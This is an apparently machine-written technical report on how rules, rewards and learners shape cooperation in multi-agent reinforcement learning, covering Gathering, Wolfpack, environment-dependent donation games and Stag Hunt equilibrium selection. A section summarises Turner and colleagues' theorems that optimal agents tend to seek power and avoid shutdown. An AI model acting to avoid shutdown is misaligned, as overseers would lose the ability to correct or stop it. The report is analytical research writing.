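The rover should change its route when the slope becomes safer, even if the rewards for arriving and crashing stay the same. When several agents learn together, a change in the rules can also affect how they treat each other. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues' apple-collecting game, agents earn points only for apples. Whether they learned to pick apples peacefully or to shoot each other depended on how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit kept a player out of the game.

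### Scarcity and conflict in Gathering

Two players move around a grid where apples grow. Picking an apple earns 1 point, and the apple then disappears for a fixed number of frames. A player can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. A player "tags" a rival by hitting it twice with the beam, which removes the rival from the game for a while.

The researchers varied how long an apple takes to return and how long a tagged player stays out, both of which are rules by the working test. At each setting, two independent deep Q-networks trained for 40 million steps in 1,000-step episodes. The researchers measured aggression by dividing the number of shots by the time both players were on the board. Without that division, long absences would have made agents look more peaceful because they had nobody to shoot.

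Agents became highly aggressive and fired more often when apples returned slowly or tagged players stayed out for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

Firing gives no direct reward and takes steps that an agent could have spent picking apples. It benefits the shooter only because removing the rival leaves more apples for the shooter. To estimate roughly when firing is worthwhile, suppose, using invented numbers, that a player can pick at most 50 apples per 100 steps, that two players split whatever grows, and that tagging a rival takes 10 steps of aiming.

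| Apples grown per 100 steps | Each player's share | One player alone | Apples lost by aiming | Apples gained if the rival is out for 25 steps | Apples gained if the rival is out for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 50 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100 or more | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When 20 apples grow per 100 steps, tagging gains the shooter more apples than it loses if the rival stays out for more than 10 steps. When 80 grow, the rival has to stay out for more than 40 steps, because the shooter misses four times as many apples while aiming. When 100 or more grow, tagging never gains the shooter apples, since it already picks them as fast as it can. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why agents didn't learn to tag when apples were very abundant.

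### Which dilemma the players face

To find out what kind of game this was, Leibo and colleagues measured a payoff matrix at each setting. Their cooperators were agents trained with plentiful apples and short absences, and their defectors were agents trained with scarce apples and long absences. They counted a matrix as a social dilemma if it met four conditions. Mutual cooperation had to be worth more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. Players also needed a motive to defect, either greed or fear.

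Most of the matrices that met these conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because a player that never fires gets no time alone with the apples when it faces a defector, whereas two defectors keep tagging each other in turn, so each gets some.

The cooperators and defectors trained under different rules, so the comparison between them is imperfect. When apples are scarce, defectors may do better partly because they trained in that setting. Still, the explanation for greed and fear doesn't depend on that advantage.

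A designer who wants less conflict could change the reward instead of the rules. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, did this to train agents with different degrees of cooperativeness, using a version of Gathering as one of their test games. They gave each agent its own reward plus a fraction $w$ of the other's. They point out that changing the supply of apples instead requires a thorough understanding of the game and access to its code.

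In the rough calculation, the effect of this reward depends on the rules. Suppose 80 apples grow per 100 steps and a tagged player stays out for 100 steps. The shooter then gains 6 apples overall from a tag and the rival loses 39, so a $w$ of one sixth is enough to make tagging a bad choice. If only 20 apples grow, the shooter gains 9 and the rival loses 9. Tagging is then worthwhile at any $w$ below 1, because every apple the rival loses goes to the shooter, whose reward gives more weight to its own apples.

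### Wolfpack changes the reward instead

In their second experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied two numbers in Wolfpack's reward function. These were the capture radius discussed earlier, within which a wolf shares in a catch, and how much more a catch is worth when both wolves are in range than when only one is. They justify the larger team reward by saying that scavengers may steal a carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves can protect it. But the game they describe has no scavengers. Scavengers that roamed the grid and ate unguarded carcasses would be part of the game's rules.

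Both a wider radius and a larger team reward led to more wolves per capture. The effect of the team reward is easier to interpret, because a wider radius counts more distant wolves as part of the catch and can therefore raise this number even if the wolves move exactly as before. Some of the increase seen with a wider radius may therefore come from how the researchers measured cooperation.

The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Sometimes they found each other first and then hunted together. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited nearby for its partner before catching it. The measured payoff matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken.

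A designer could also encourage joint hunting by changing the rules. Suppose a new hunt starts after each catch, hunting alone takes 20 steps, and hunting together takes 30. Without discounting, a wolf earns more by hunting jointly only if a team catch is worth more than 1.5 times a lone catch. If it is worth only 1.2 times as much, the designer could raise the reward, or redraw the map so that a joint hunt takes fewer than 24 steps.

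### The same change in the learner, opposite effects

In their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the games the same and varied each agent's discount factor, the amount of past experience it stored for training, and the size of its neural network.

In both games, agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily. In Gathering, this makes sense because the benefit of tagging comes later. In the rough calculation with 20 apples per 100 steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should tag a rival if that removes the rival for at least 12 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, tagging isn't worthwhile however long the rival is gone, because the time spent aiming reduces the value of the later apples to about a third.

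Storing more experience reduced defection in both games. The researchers suggest that extra experience helps Gathering players dodge the beam more than it helps them aim, and that it gives wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. A larger network makes it easier to learn the harder behaviour, which is defecting in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

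This result is good evidence that knowing both games can be Prisoner's Dilemmas isn't enough to predict how a change in the learner will affect cooperation. It doesn't show that the same change would affect cooperation differently in two games with identical payoffs, because the researchers didn't match the payoffs between the games. Larger networks may also produce strategies that earn different amounts against each other, which would change the measured payoff matrix.

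### When actions change the environment

A higher discount factor gives more weight to future consequences, and the rules determine what those consequences are. Patience makes cooperation possible under grim trigger because defecting now means losing the partner's cooperation later. In Gathering, patient agents defect more because tagging now means having more apples later.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study rules under which defection damages the environment. Their simplest case is a donation game with a good state and a poor state. A player cooperates by giving up $c$ of its own payoff to give its partner a benefit of $b_A$ in the good state or a smaller benefit of $b_B$ in the poor one. The next round takes place in the good state if both players cooperate and in the poor state otherwise. The players see which state they are in but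 don't remember what their partner did.

Suppose both players always cooperate, and one considers defecting once. It saves $c$ now. In the next round, its partner still cooperates, but the benefit is $b_B$ instead of $b_A$. Both players' cooperation then restores the good state, so nothing else changes. Cooperating is therefore better if

$$\gamma(b_A-b_B)>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma>\frac{c}{b_A-b_B}$$

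The same comparison applies in the poor state, where defecting delays the return of the good state by one round. With $b_A=5$, $b_B=2$ and $c=1$, the discount factor must exceed 1/3 for always cooperating to be worth more than defecting once. Starting in the good state with a discount factor of 0.5, always cooperating is worth 8 and defecting once is worth 7.5. At 0.2, the values are 5 and 5.4.

The players could instead cooperate in the good state and defect in the poor one. A single defection then traps both players in the poor state, since neither can restore the good state alone. Always cooperating in the good state yields a return of $(b_A-c)/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting yields $b_A$ once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore requires $\gamma>c/b_A$, which is 1/5 with these numbers. Grim trigger has the same threshold in a donation game with benefit $b_A$, but here the punishment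 is the move to the poor state, so the players don't have to remember past actions.

Geng and colleagues prove that a set of strategies is stable for learners when, in every situation, the prescribed action has a strictly higher expected return than any alternative. Stable here means that learners whose estimates are slightly disturbed will return to the same strategies. The proof covers small-step Q-learning with a fixed exploration rate, as well as a method that adjusts the strategy directly using value estimates. Their formulas give these results for the example:

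| What both players do | Stable when exploration is very rare | Stable when players act at random 10 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both states | $\gamma$ above 0.33 | $\gamma$ above 0.37 |
| Cooperate only in the good state | $\gamma$ above 0.20 | $\gamma$ between 0.23 and 0.88 |
| Cooperate only in the poor state | Never | Never |
| Defect in both states | Always | Always |

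The strategy of cooperating only in the good state can become unstable when agents are too patient. Suppose agents act at random 1 per cent of the time. An agent that cooperates alone in the poor state loses 1 each round, but after about 200 rounds on average its partner also cooperates by accident. This restores the good state, where the two earn 4 each per round for about 100 rounds before one of them defects by accident. For a sufficiently patient agent, the later gain outweighs the earlier losses, so cooperating in the poor state becomes better than defecting. At this exploration rate, the strategy is unstable above a discount factor of about 0.985.

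In simulations with the same costs and benefits, the researchers used a discount factor of 0.999 and gradually reduced exploration to 1 per cent. The agents began by defecting in both states but consistently learned to cooperate in both. Mutual defection is also stable, so the condition on the discount factor can't explain why the agents switched to cooperation. Geng and colleagues attribute the switch to random variation in the small samples of experience from which the agents learn.

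Cooperation in this game depends on the rule that links the players' actions to the next state. If the state changed at random instead, with the same rewards, defecting would be best at every discount factor, because a player without memory still could not punish its partner and cooperating would no longer improve the environment.

Memory can sustain cooperation without a changing environment, but the stable strategies differ. Geng and colleagues find that the forgiving strategy described earlier, which switches after a bad payoff, is stable in an ordinary donation game if $\gamma>c/(b-c)$. A defector saves $c$ but then loses a round of mutual cooperation, worth $b-c$. Unconditional cooperation is never stable in that game, because a defector faces no later loss. It can be stable in the game with two states, because the environment gets worse after a defection even if the partner keeps cooperating.

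#### Larger groups

The link between actions and the environment weakens in larger groups. Geng and colleagues also study a game in which each of $k$ players can contribute $c$ to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of $r_A$ in the good state or $r_B$ in the poor state, and all players share it equally. In the good state, the chance of moving to the poor state equals the fraction of players who defect. The group can return to the good state only if everyone contributes.

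A lone defector in the good state saves $c$ but gets back $r_Ac/k$ less from the pool. It also has a one in $k$ chance of making the next round worse by $(r_A-r_B)c$. Contributing is therefore better if

$$k<r_A+\gamma(r_A-r_B)$$

The simulations used growth factors of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.999, which puts the limit on group size just below 4.4 players. Cooperation should therefore be stable in groups of three or four but not five. In the simulations, it emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

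### What the rules predict when the reward is unknown

So far, predicting behaviour has required knowing both the rules and the reward, but some rules make certain choices likely under many different rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to one ending, and the right branch lets it choose between two others. If the agent cares only about the ending, it should go left only if the left ending is the best of the three. The three endings can be ranked in six ways, and the left one comes first in two of them. If all rankings are equally likely, the right branch is best two thirds of the time.

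Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. When the necessary symmetries hold, at least as many of these reassignments favour the branch with more options as favour the other branch. In their Pac-Man example, moving towards a ghost ends the game, while moving away leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is best under most reassignments, even though few of them resemble the game's normal score.

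#### What the theorem requires

The theorem concerns optimal strategies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and its reward depends on that state. The larger branch must also contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would turn the smaller branch's options into options of the larger branch. Having more endings may not be enough if chance affects which endings the agent reaches, because the larger branch may then not contain such a copy.

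The version about endings also requires the agent to care only about its long-run average reward, because otherwise the distances to the endings matter. Suppose the three endings give one-time rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in some order, and the two on the right take ten steps longer to reach than the one on the left. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the right is worth about as much as a reward of 3.5 on the left. Going left is then best whenever the left ending gives 10 or 5, which happens in four of the six orderings. Going right is best in most orderings only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.933.

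Turner and colleagues have another version that works at any discount factor, but it requires a closer match between the branches. The larger branch must contain a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one, including how long each part takes.

The word "most" refers to a count of reward reassignments, and a designer may be much more likely to choose some than others. In the corridor with three exits, a penalty of 10 per step made the pit the best exit. Designers often use step penalties, but a random reassignment would rarely give every corridor square the same loss and leave the exit rewards unchanged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but argue that it may still be hard to find one that avoids harmful power-seeking.

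#### Power and the best route

Here, an agent's power in a state means roughly the average return it could get from there under many different reward functions. For example, suppose every ending's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the agent only cares about where it ends up. A state with one possible ending has a power of 1/2. With two endings to choose from, power rises to 2/3, the expected reward of the better one, and with three it rises to 3/4.

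The best action doesn't always lead to the state with more power. Turner and colleagues give an example with two routes, one to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The first route can reach both of the second route's endings plus one more, so it is needed only when that extra ending is the best of the three. This happens under only a third of reward functions. The simple two-branch argument doesn't apply because the routes share some endings.

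Turner and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that people might want to switch off. A designer can represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. If other lasting options exist, the theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reassignments of the reward. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove future AI systems will seek power, partly because trained agents rarely follow optimal strategies.

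#### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem applies to optimal strategies, which is a serious limitation because a learner may never discover some of the options that the theorem counts. In an example by Turner and colleagues, a left branch has two endings that are easy to reach. A right branch has three, but two of them each require finding one action among an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will in practice find only one ending there and two on the left.

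In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) respond to this objection by replacing optimality with a weaker condition. They treat an agent's decision-making as a procedure with adjustable settings, such as the training rewards. The procedure is retargetable if, when a combination of settings makes it choose the smaller of two sets of outcomes, rearranging those settings can make it choose the larger set. If each combination that favours the smaller set has $n$ rearrangements that favour the larger one, and no two combinations share any of these rearrangements, then at least $n$ times as many combinations favour the larger set as the smaller.

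With one ending on the left and two on the right, an optimal agent meets this condition with $n=2$. If the left ending is best, swapping its reward with that of either ending on the right makes the right branch best. But a procedure needn't choose well to meet the condition. For example, it could take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, go left on 1, and go right on anything else. Five of the six settings then lead right, even though the procedure doesn't compare the endings. The argument doesn't apply to a procedure that always goes left, because such a procedure isn't retargetable.

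This reply to the objection is useful, but whether a given training method is retargetable remains an empirical question. The Q-learners described earlier that never explore would keep cooperating through many changes to the reward for defecting, because they never defect and so never receive it. Researchers can learn little about such learners by counting possible rewards. To test whether a training method is retargetable, they could swap the rewards of two outcomes, retrain the agent, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

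Turner and Tadepalli apply their argument to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which rewards are so rare that learning agents long struggled with it. They argue that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because they can train an agent to reach a wider range of goals. They also note that a trained agent may not be trying to maximise its reward. The reward changes the agent's network during training, but the trained agent may not pursue reward in new situations. Their result needs only a reliable link between the rewards used in training and the outcomes the agent brings about.

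The original theorem also assumes that everything outside the agent is a fixed environment, so it covers a multiplayer game only if the other players' strategies stay the same. Even then, it wouldn't predict that Gathering players avoid being tagged, because a tagged player eventually returns with the same long-run options as before. If a tag removed a player permanently, and players could see the whole board, avoiding being tagged would be best under most reward functions.

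Having fewer options can be an advantage when other players respond. In the game of Chicken given earlier, if one player visibly gives up the ability to cooperate before the game begins, the other player's best reply is to cooperate, which earns 1 instead of 0. The first player then gets 4, the highest payoff in the game.

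## Which equilibrium learners reach when there are several

The Stag Hunt, as shown earlier, has two equilibria. The two players either cooperate by hunting a stag together for a high reward or both defect by foraging separately for a lower one. Game theorists call joint hunting the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both players earn more from it than from foraging, but learners often end up foraging.

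### How confident a hunter has to be

In the notation used earlier, a player who believes that its partner will hunt with probability $p$ expects $pR+(1-p)S$ from hunting and $pT+(1-p)P$ from foraging. Hunting is the better reply if $p$ is above

$$p^*=\frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

Here $P-S$ is how much less hunting earns than foraging when the partner doesn't hunt, and $R-T$ is how much more it earns when the partner does. In the Stag Hunt given earlier, both differences are 1, so $p^*$ is one half, the same dividing line as for the two replicator learners.

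Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on a version in which joint hunting is worth 2 and foraging is worth 1 whatever the partner does. A lone hunter, whom the stag gores, gets $g$. The threshold is then

$$p^*=\frac{1-g}{2-g}$$

which is 0.5 at $g=0$, 0.75 at $g=-2$ and 0.9 at $g=-8$. Nobody receives $g$ in either equilibrium, and changing it leaves both equilibria in place. It still affects which one the players reach.

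Peysakhovich and Lerer explain this with a simple learning model. Each player has a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the best reply to that belief, and then adjusts the belief towards what it saw the partner do. If both beliefs start above $p^*$, both players hunt, which raises both beliefs, so they keep hunting. If both start below $p^*$, both players forage and keep foraging. These two sets of starting beliefs lie in the basins of attraction of the hunting and foraging equilibria, respectively.

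When one belief starts above the threshold and the other below it, the outcome depends on how the players learn. Suppose $p^*$ is 0.75, the first player's belief starts at 0.9 and the second's at 0.6, and each belief moves a tenth of the way towards the latest observation. The first player hunts and sees its partner forage, so its belief falls to 0.81 and then to 0.73. The second player's belief rises only to 0.64 and then to 0.68. After two rounds both beliefs are below 0.75, so both players forage from then on. If the second player's belief had moved four tenths of the way instead, it would have reached 0.76 after one round. The first player's belief would still have been 0.81, so both would have hunted from then on.

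If each starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a pair with a threshold of 0.75 is certain to hunt in 1 case out of 16 and certain to forage in 9. In the other 6 cases, the outcome depends on the learning rule.

The same number helps predict what people do. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which the safe action pays $K$ whatever the partner does, and the risky action is the better reply for a fraction $(70-K)/60$ of possible beliefs. Raising $K$ from 25 to 55 cuts that fraction from 0.75 to 0.25. The paper cites earlier evidence that people choose the risky action more often when this fraction is larger.

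### Risk dominance and rare mistakes

An action is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. Hunting is therefore risk-dominant when $p^*$ is below one half, and foraging is when $p^*$ is above it. Peysakhovich and Lerer reverse this inequality in a footnote, though they correctly add that the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction.

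The risk-dominant action is not always the safe one. Foraging is the safe action in every Stag Hunt because its worst payoff is higher than the payoff for hunting alone. But if a lone hunter gets 0.5, $p^*$ is one third, so hunting is risk-dominant.

Two 1993 papers made risk dominance important in the theory of learning. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread but random mutations never stop. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young studied individuals who choose best replies to incomplete information about others' past choices, and who occasionally make mistakes. As mutations or mistakes become very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable. In two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, meaning that a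 player who switches alone does worse, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

An example with 20 players shows why. Each player chooses the best reply to the share of the group that hunted in the last round, and $p^*$ is 0.75. If everyone is hunting, foraging becomes the better reply once 6 players forage by mistake in the same round. For a group that is all foraging to switch to hunting, 16 players have to make a mistake in the same round. When mistakes are rare, 16 at once are far less likely than 6, so in the long run the group is almost always foraging.

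However, the long-run prediction can take a very long time to hold. If each player makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, a group that starts out hunting takes about 30 million rounds on average to switch to foraging, and around $2\times10^{28}$ to switch back. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Ellison with pointing out how slow these switches can be, although he and others later found that they can be faster when the population moves between equilibria in small steps. For agents that train for a few million rounds, the starting point may matter much more than the long-run prediction.

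The prediction also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman showed that a suitable choice of mistake rates can make any stable state the selected one. In the group of 20, if players made mistakes 22 per cent of the time when everyone was foraging and 1 per cent when everyone was hunting, a switch to hunting would be more likely than a switch to foraging. The assumption of equal rates is doubtful for learning agents, which often explore less as they become more certain of their best action.

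Log-linear learning is one of the two main examples in *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2022). Under this rule, the relative time learners spend in each equilibrium can be calculated exactly, even when mistakes are common. One player at a time chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is what the action would earn against the partner's current action and $\tau$ is a temperature. Players are therefore less likely to make mistakes that lose them more. At $g=-2$, a player who leaves joint hunting loses 1, while a player who leaves joint foraging loses 3. The learners spend $e^{(3-1)/\tau}$ times as long in joint foraging as in joint hunting, which is about 55 times as long at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, they spend nearly all their time in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

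Collins and colleagues extend this kind of result to games in which past play changes the payoffs. They assume that past play can make the selected action more attractive than it is in a fixed reference game, but never less.

### Caring about the partner's reward

A designer can move the threshold without changing the rules by making a player care about what its partner gets. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such an agent prosocial. It learns from

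$$U_i=(1-\alpha)\,r_i+\alpha\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $r_j$ is its partner's. At $\alpha=0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it gives both rewards equal weight. With $g=-2$, the two kinds of agent face these payoffs:

| Agent and action | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, hunts | 2 | −2 |
| Selfish, forages | 1 | 1 |
| Prosocial, hunts | 2 | −0.5 |
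| Prosocial, forages | −0.5 | 1 |

For the prosocial agent, hunting alone is 1.5 worse than foraging, instead of 3 as for a selfish agent, because the partner's safe point counts too. Failing to join a partner who hunts is 2.5 worse than joining, instead of 1, because the stag gores the partner. The threshold is therefore $1.5/(2.5+1.5)=0.375$, half the selfish agent's, and hunting is now risk-dominant. If both players are prosocial, the log-linear learners at a temperature of 0.5 spend about 7 times as long hunting together as foraging together.

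Unlike the bonus for a partner's cooperation discussed earlier, prosociality moves the threshold even in a one-round game, because the partner's reward also depends on what the agent does.

In general,

$$p^*(\alpha)=\frac{(P-S)-\alpha(T-S)}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

so the threshold falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem covers every two-by-two Stag Hunt with $R>T\geq P>S$. It states that the basin of joint hunting grows with either player's prosociality, and that if even one player's $\alpha$ is high enough, joint hunting is the only outcome that attracts learners from starting points where both still use both actions. From their proof, hunting becomes at least as good as foraging against any partner once $\alpha$ reaches $(P-S)/(T-S)$. In the standard Stag Hunt that is one third. In the game with $T=P=1$ it is 1, so an agent would have to ignore its own reward completely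 before it would hunt regardless of its belief.

They then trained pairs of policy-gradient learners on this second game with different values of $g$. Selfish pairs often failed to hunt when $g$ was low. Making both agents prosocial with $\alpha=0.5$ led to more hunting, and making only one prosocial helped almost as much, though neither guaranteed it.

The thresholds don't explain why one prosocial agent was nearly enough. With starting beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $g=-2$, the share of pairs certain to hunt rises from 6 per cent with no prosocial agent to 16 per cent with one and 39 per cent with two. One prosocial agent also halves the share certain to forage, from 56 to 28 per cent, but in more than half of all cases the outcome then depends on the learning rule. The experimental result suggests that many of these pairs ended up hunting. One likely reason is that a prosocial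 agent keeps hunting at beliefs that would make a selfish agent stop, which gives its partner more time to learn that hunting is worthwhile.

A designer who controls only one agent and cares only about that agent's own reward may still do better by making it prosocial, because both agents in a pair settle on the same action. But Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that an agent whose partner never adapts would do better to be selfish, and that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Counting the partner's reward can also add noise to the training signal and slow learning.

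### When there are more than two players

Peysakhovich and Lerer also put five agents on a network. Each chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star, where four agents were connected only to a fifth in the centre, making just the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent made little difference.

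The thresholds explain this. An outer agent in the star plays only against the centre, so hunting is its best reply once the centre hunts reliably. In the fully connected group with $g=-2$, three of a selfish agent's four neighbours must hunt for hunting to break even, and one prosocial agent is only one of those three.

Their weak-link game was even harder. Five players each choose an effort $e$ from 0 to 5, and each receives $A\min_j(e_j)-e_i$, so the lowest effort in the group sets the benefit everyone receives. If $A$ is above 1, every outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and the best one is for everyone to choose 5. The agents coordinated poorly on that equilibrium even when all five were prosocial and $A$ was high.

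A rough calculation shows how hard it is for learners to get started. Suppose the other four players choose their efforts at random. If a player raises its effort from 4 to 5, the return increases only if all four others choose 5. That has a probability of 1 in 1,296, so the extra effort raises the player's expected reward only if $A$ is above 1,296. Now suppose the player gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average. Everyone already receives the same return from the project, so that part of its reward doesn't change. The cost of its effort falls from 1 to 0.6 per unit, but $A$ still has to be above about 778.

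### Changing how the stag moves

A player in the two-by-two Stag Hunt can hunt just by choosing to, but in a gridworld it has to reach the stag at the same moment as its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that this affected which equilibrium their agents reached. In one of their grid games, plants were worth 1 point to the agent that picked them young, or 2 points to both agents if it waited until they were mature. Making one agent prosocial helped the pair reach the better equilibrium in this game, because even agents moving at random often came across mature plants. It helped little in a gridworld Stag Hunt where the stag chased the nearest agent, since early in training the stag usually reached one agent while the other was somewhere else. When the stag ran away instead, agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to step on it together by chance.

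Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) tested such rule changes more systematically in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Their game has two agents, a stag and two plants on a five-by-five grid, and both agents can see everything. Agents get 25 each for stepping on the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for stepping on the stag alone. An agent that has received a reward stops moving, and the episode ends when both have received one.

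The researchers kept these rewards fixed and varied three rules. The agents started either in the two upper corners or at random, the stag started either in the centre or at random, and the stag either followed the nearest agent or moved at random. They trained five pairs of independent policy-gradient learners for 4 million steps under each of the eight combinations. Two foragers earn 4 between them and two hunters earn 50, so the average reward shows roughly what a pair learned.

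| Stag's movement | Agents' start | Stag's start | What the pairs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows nearest agent | Fixed or random | Fixed or random | A mixture that included joint hunting |
| Random | Fixed | Random | A mixture that included joint hunting |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Almost only foraging |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Almost only foraging |
| Random | Random | Random | Almost only foraging |

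Yasir and colleagues attribute the foraging to complexity, meaning the number of rules that involve chance. That number alone doesn't fit the results very well. Pairs foraged in one variant where only the stag's movement was random, but learned to hunt in two variants with two random elements. The failures have a randomly moving stag in common, though one variant is an exception to this pattern.

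To test whether hunting was possible in the three foraging variants, the researchers trained new pairs in two stages. For the first 500 rounds of training updates, they set the foraging reward to 0 and subtracted 0.5 per step to discourage waiting. For the next 500, they restored the original rewards. The pairs then earned far more than foragers could, so they were able to hunt together and kept doing so after foraging was rewarded again.

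The researchers also took trained hunters from these pairs. They played hunters and foragers against each other for 5,000 episodes per combination and measured the payoff matrices below, which show the first player's average reward. This report adds the last column.

| Starting squares, with a randomly moving stag | Two hunters | Hunter with forager | Forager with hunter | Two foragers | $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
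| Agents and stag fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| Agents and stag random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

All three are Stag Hunts. The trained hunters fell far short of the average of 25 that two hunters would get if they always succeeded. In the last row, they caught the stag together in only about a third of episodes.

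#### Why the payoff matrix gives the wrong prediction

Yasir and colleagues conclude that the foraging pairs reached the risk-dominant equilibrium. The following check, which is this report's own calculation, contradicts that. With rewards of 25, 2 and −1,

$$p^*=\frac{2-(-1)}{(25-2)+(2-(-1))}=\frac{3}{26}\approx0.115$$

Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage, hunting is worth 12 on average and foraging 2, so hunting is risk-dominant, although foraging is safer. Hunting is also risk-dominant in the measured matrices, where it is the better choice for both players once the partner's probability of hunting exceeds a threshold between about 0.10 and 0.19. Stochastic stability would favour hunting too, because it takes fewer mistakes to end universal foraging than universal hunting. In a group of 20 with a threshold of 3/26, the numbers are 3 and 18.

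The payoff matrices predict hunting in all three variants where ordinary training produced foraging. Discounting doesn't explain the difference. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, a joint hunt would have to take about 250 steps longer than foraging before its reward of 25 was worth less than 2.

As a baseline, Yasir and colleagues trained a single controller that moved both agents and maximised their combined reward. Its rewards settled at a low level in the same three variants. The researchers take this as more evidence that complexity leads to worse outcomes, which may be right, but the risk of an unreliable partner can't explain the result, because the controller had no partner. More likely, the learners had trouble discovering joint hunting by exploration.

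The threshold helps explain how that could happen. In the matrix, $p$ is the chance that the partner uses a trained hunting strategy, but at the start of training an agent's return from hunting depends on the chance that an untrained partner happens to step on the stag at the same moment. If the partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, that chance is 4 per cent, well below the 11.5 per cent needed. Stepping on the stag is then worth 0.04 on average, compared with 2 for a plant, so the agent learns to avoid the stag. Once both agents walk straight to the plants, episodes end quickly and they get even less practice at hunting. The single controller has the same difficulty, because it must also bring both agents to the stag together before it can learn that this is worth 50.

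The two-stage training fits this explanation, since removing the foraging reward gave the agents a reason to keep trying until they found something better. Other evidence fits it less well. Yasir and colleagues also searched for better training settings, including bonuses for varied behaviour, and then trained for 12,000 rounds of updates instead of 1,000, but the pairs still foraged. Random variation may be a poor way to discover an action that two agents have to time together, and too much of it could make the timing harder. But that wouldn't explain why pairs learned to hunt in one of the four variants with a randomly moving stag. It is also unclear how much the thresholds differed, because the researchers didn't measure payoff matrices for the five variants where hunting succeeded.

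### Learning methods that favour one equilibrium

Several recent papers change the learner instead of the rules or the rewards. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to policy-gradient learners to account for their partners' learning. A corrected learner considers its reward against the partner's current strategy and also estimates how its own strategy will affect the partner's next updates. In the Stag Hunt, this gives hunting stag an added benefit, because it teaches the partner to hunt stag too.

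Pairs of learners started from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of initial hunting probabilities. Ordinary learners reached joint hunting from 27.0 per cent of the starting points, and corrected learners from 42.6 per cent. Most of the starting points that switched to hunting were near the boundary between the two basins of attraction, and none switched from hunting to foraging. A stronger correction raised the share to 62.8 per cent. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose from 8 to 37 per cent of runs.

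The correction can also pull learners slightly away from the desired equilibrium, so the researchers recommend fading it out once the pair is inside the right basin. Their proof that the basin grows applies only where the correction points towards that equilibrium. The results with neural networks were fragile. In a cooking game, the version with only the partner correction had the highest average return, 4.77 over 25 runs, but one run with a return of 117 accounts for almost all of that average. The median return was zero for every method.

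Learners' attitude to risk can also affect which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each get 4 if they both choose the first action and 3 if they both choose the second. If their choices differ, the player who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 2. The second action is risk-dominant because $p^*$ for the first is 0.6. The paper proves that in large populations, sufficiently risk-seeking learners select the first equilibrium in the long run, while sufficiently risk-averse learners select the second, whose action has the better worst case.

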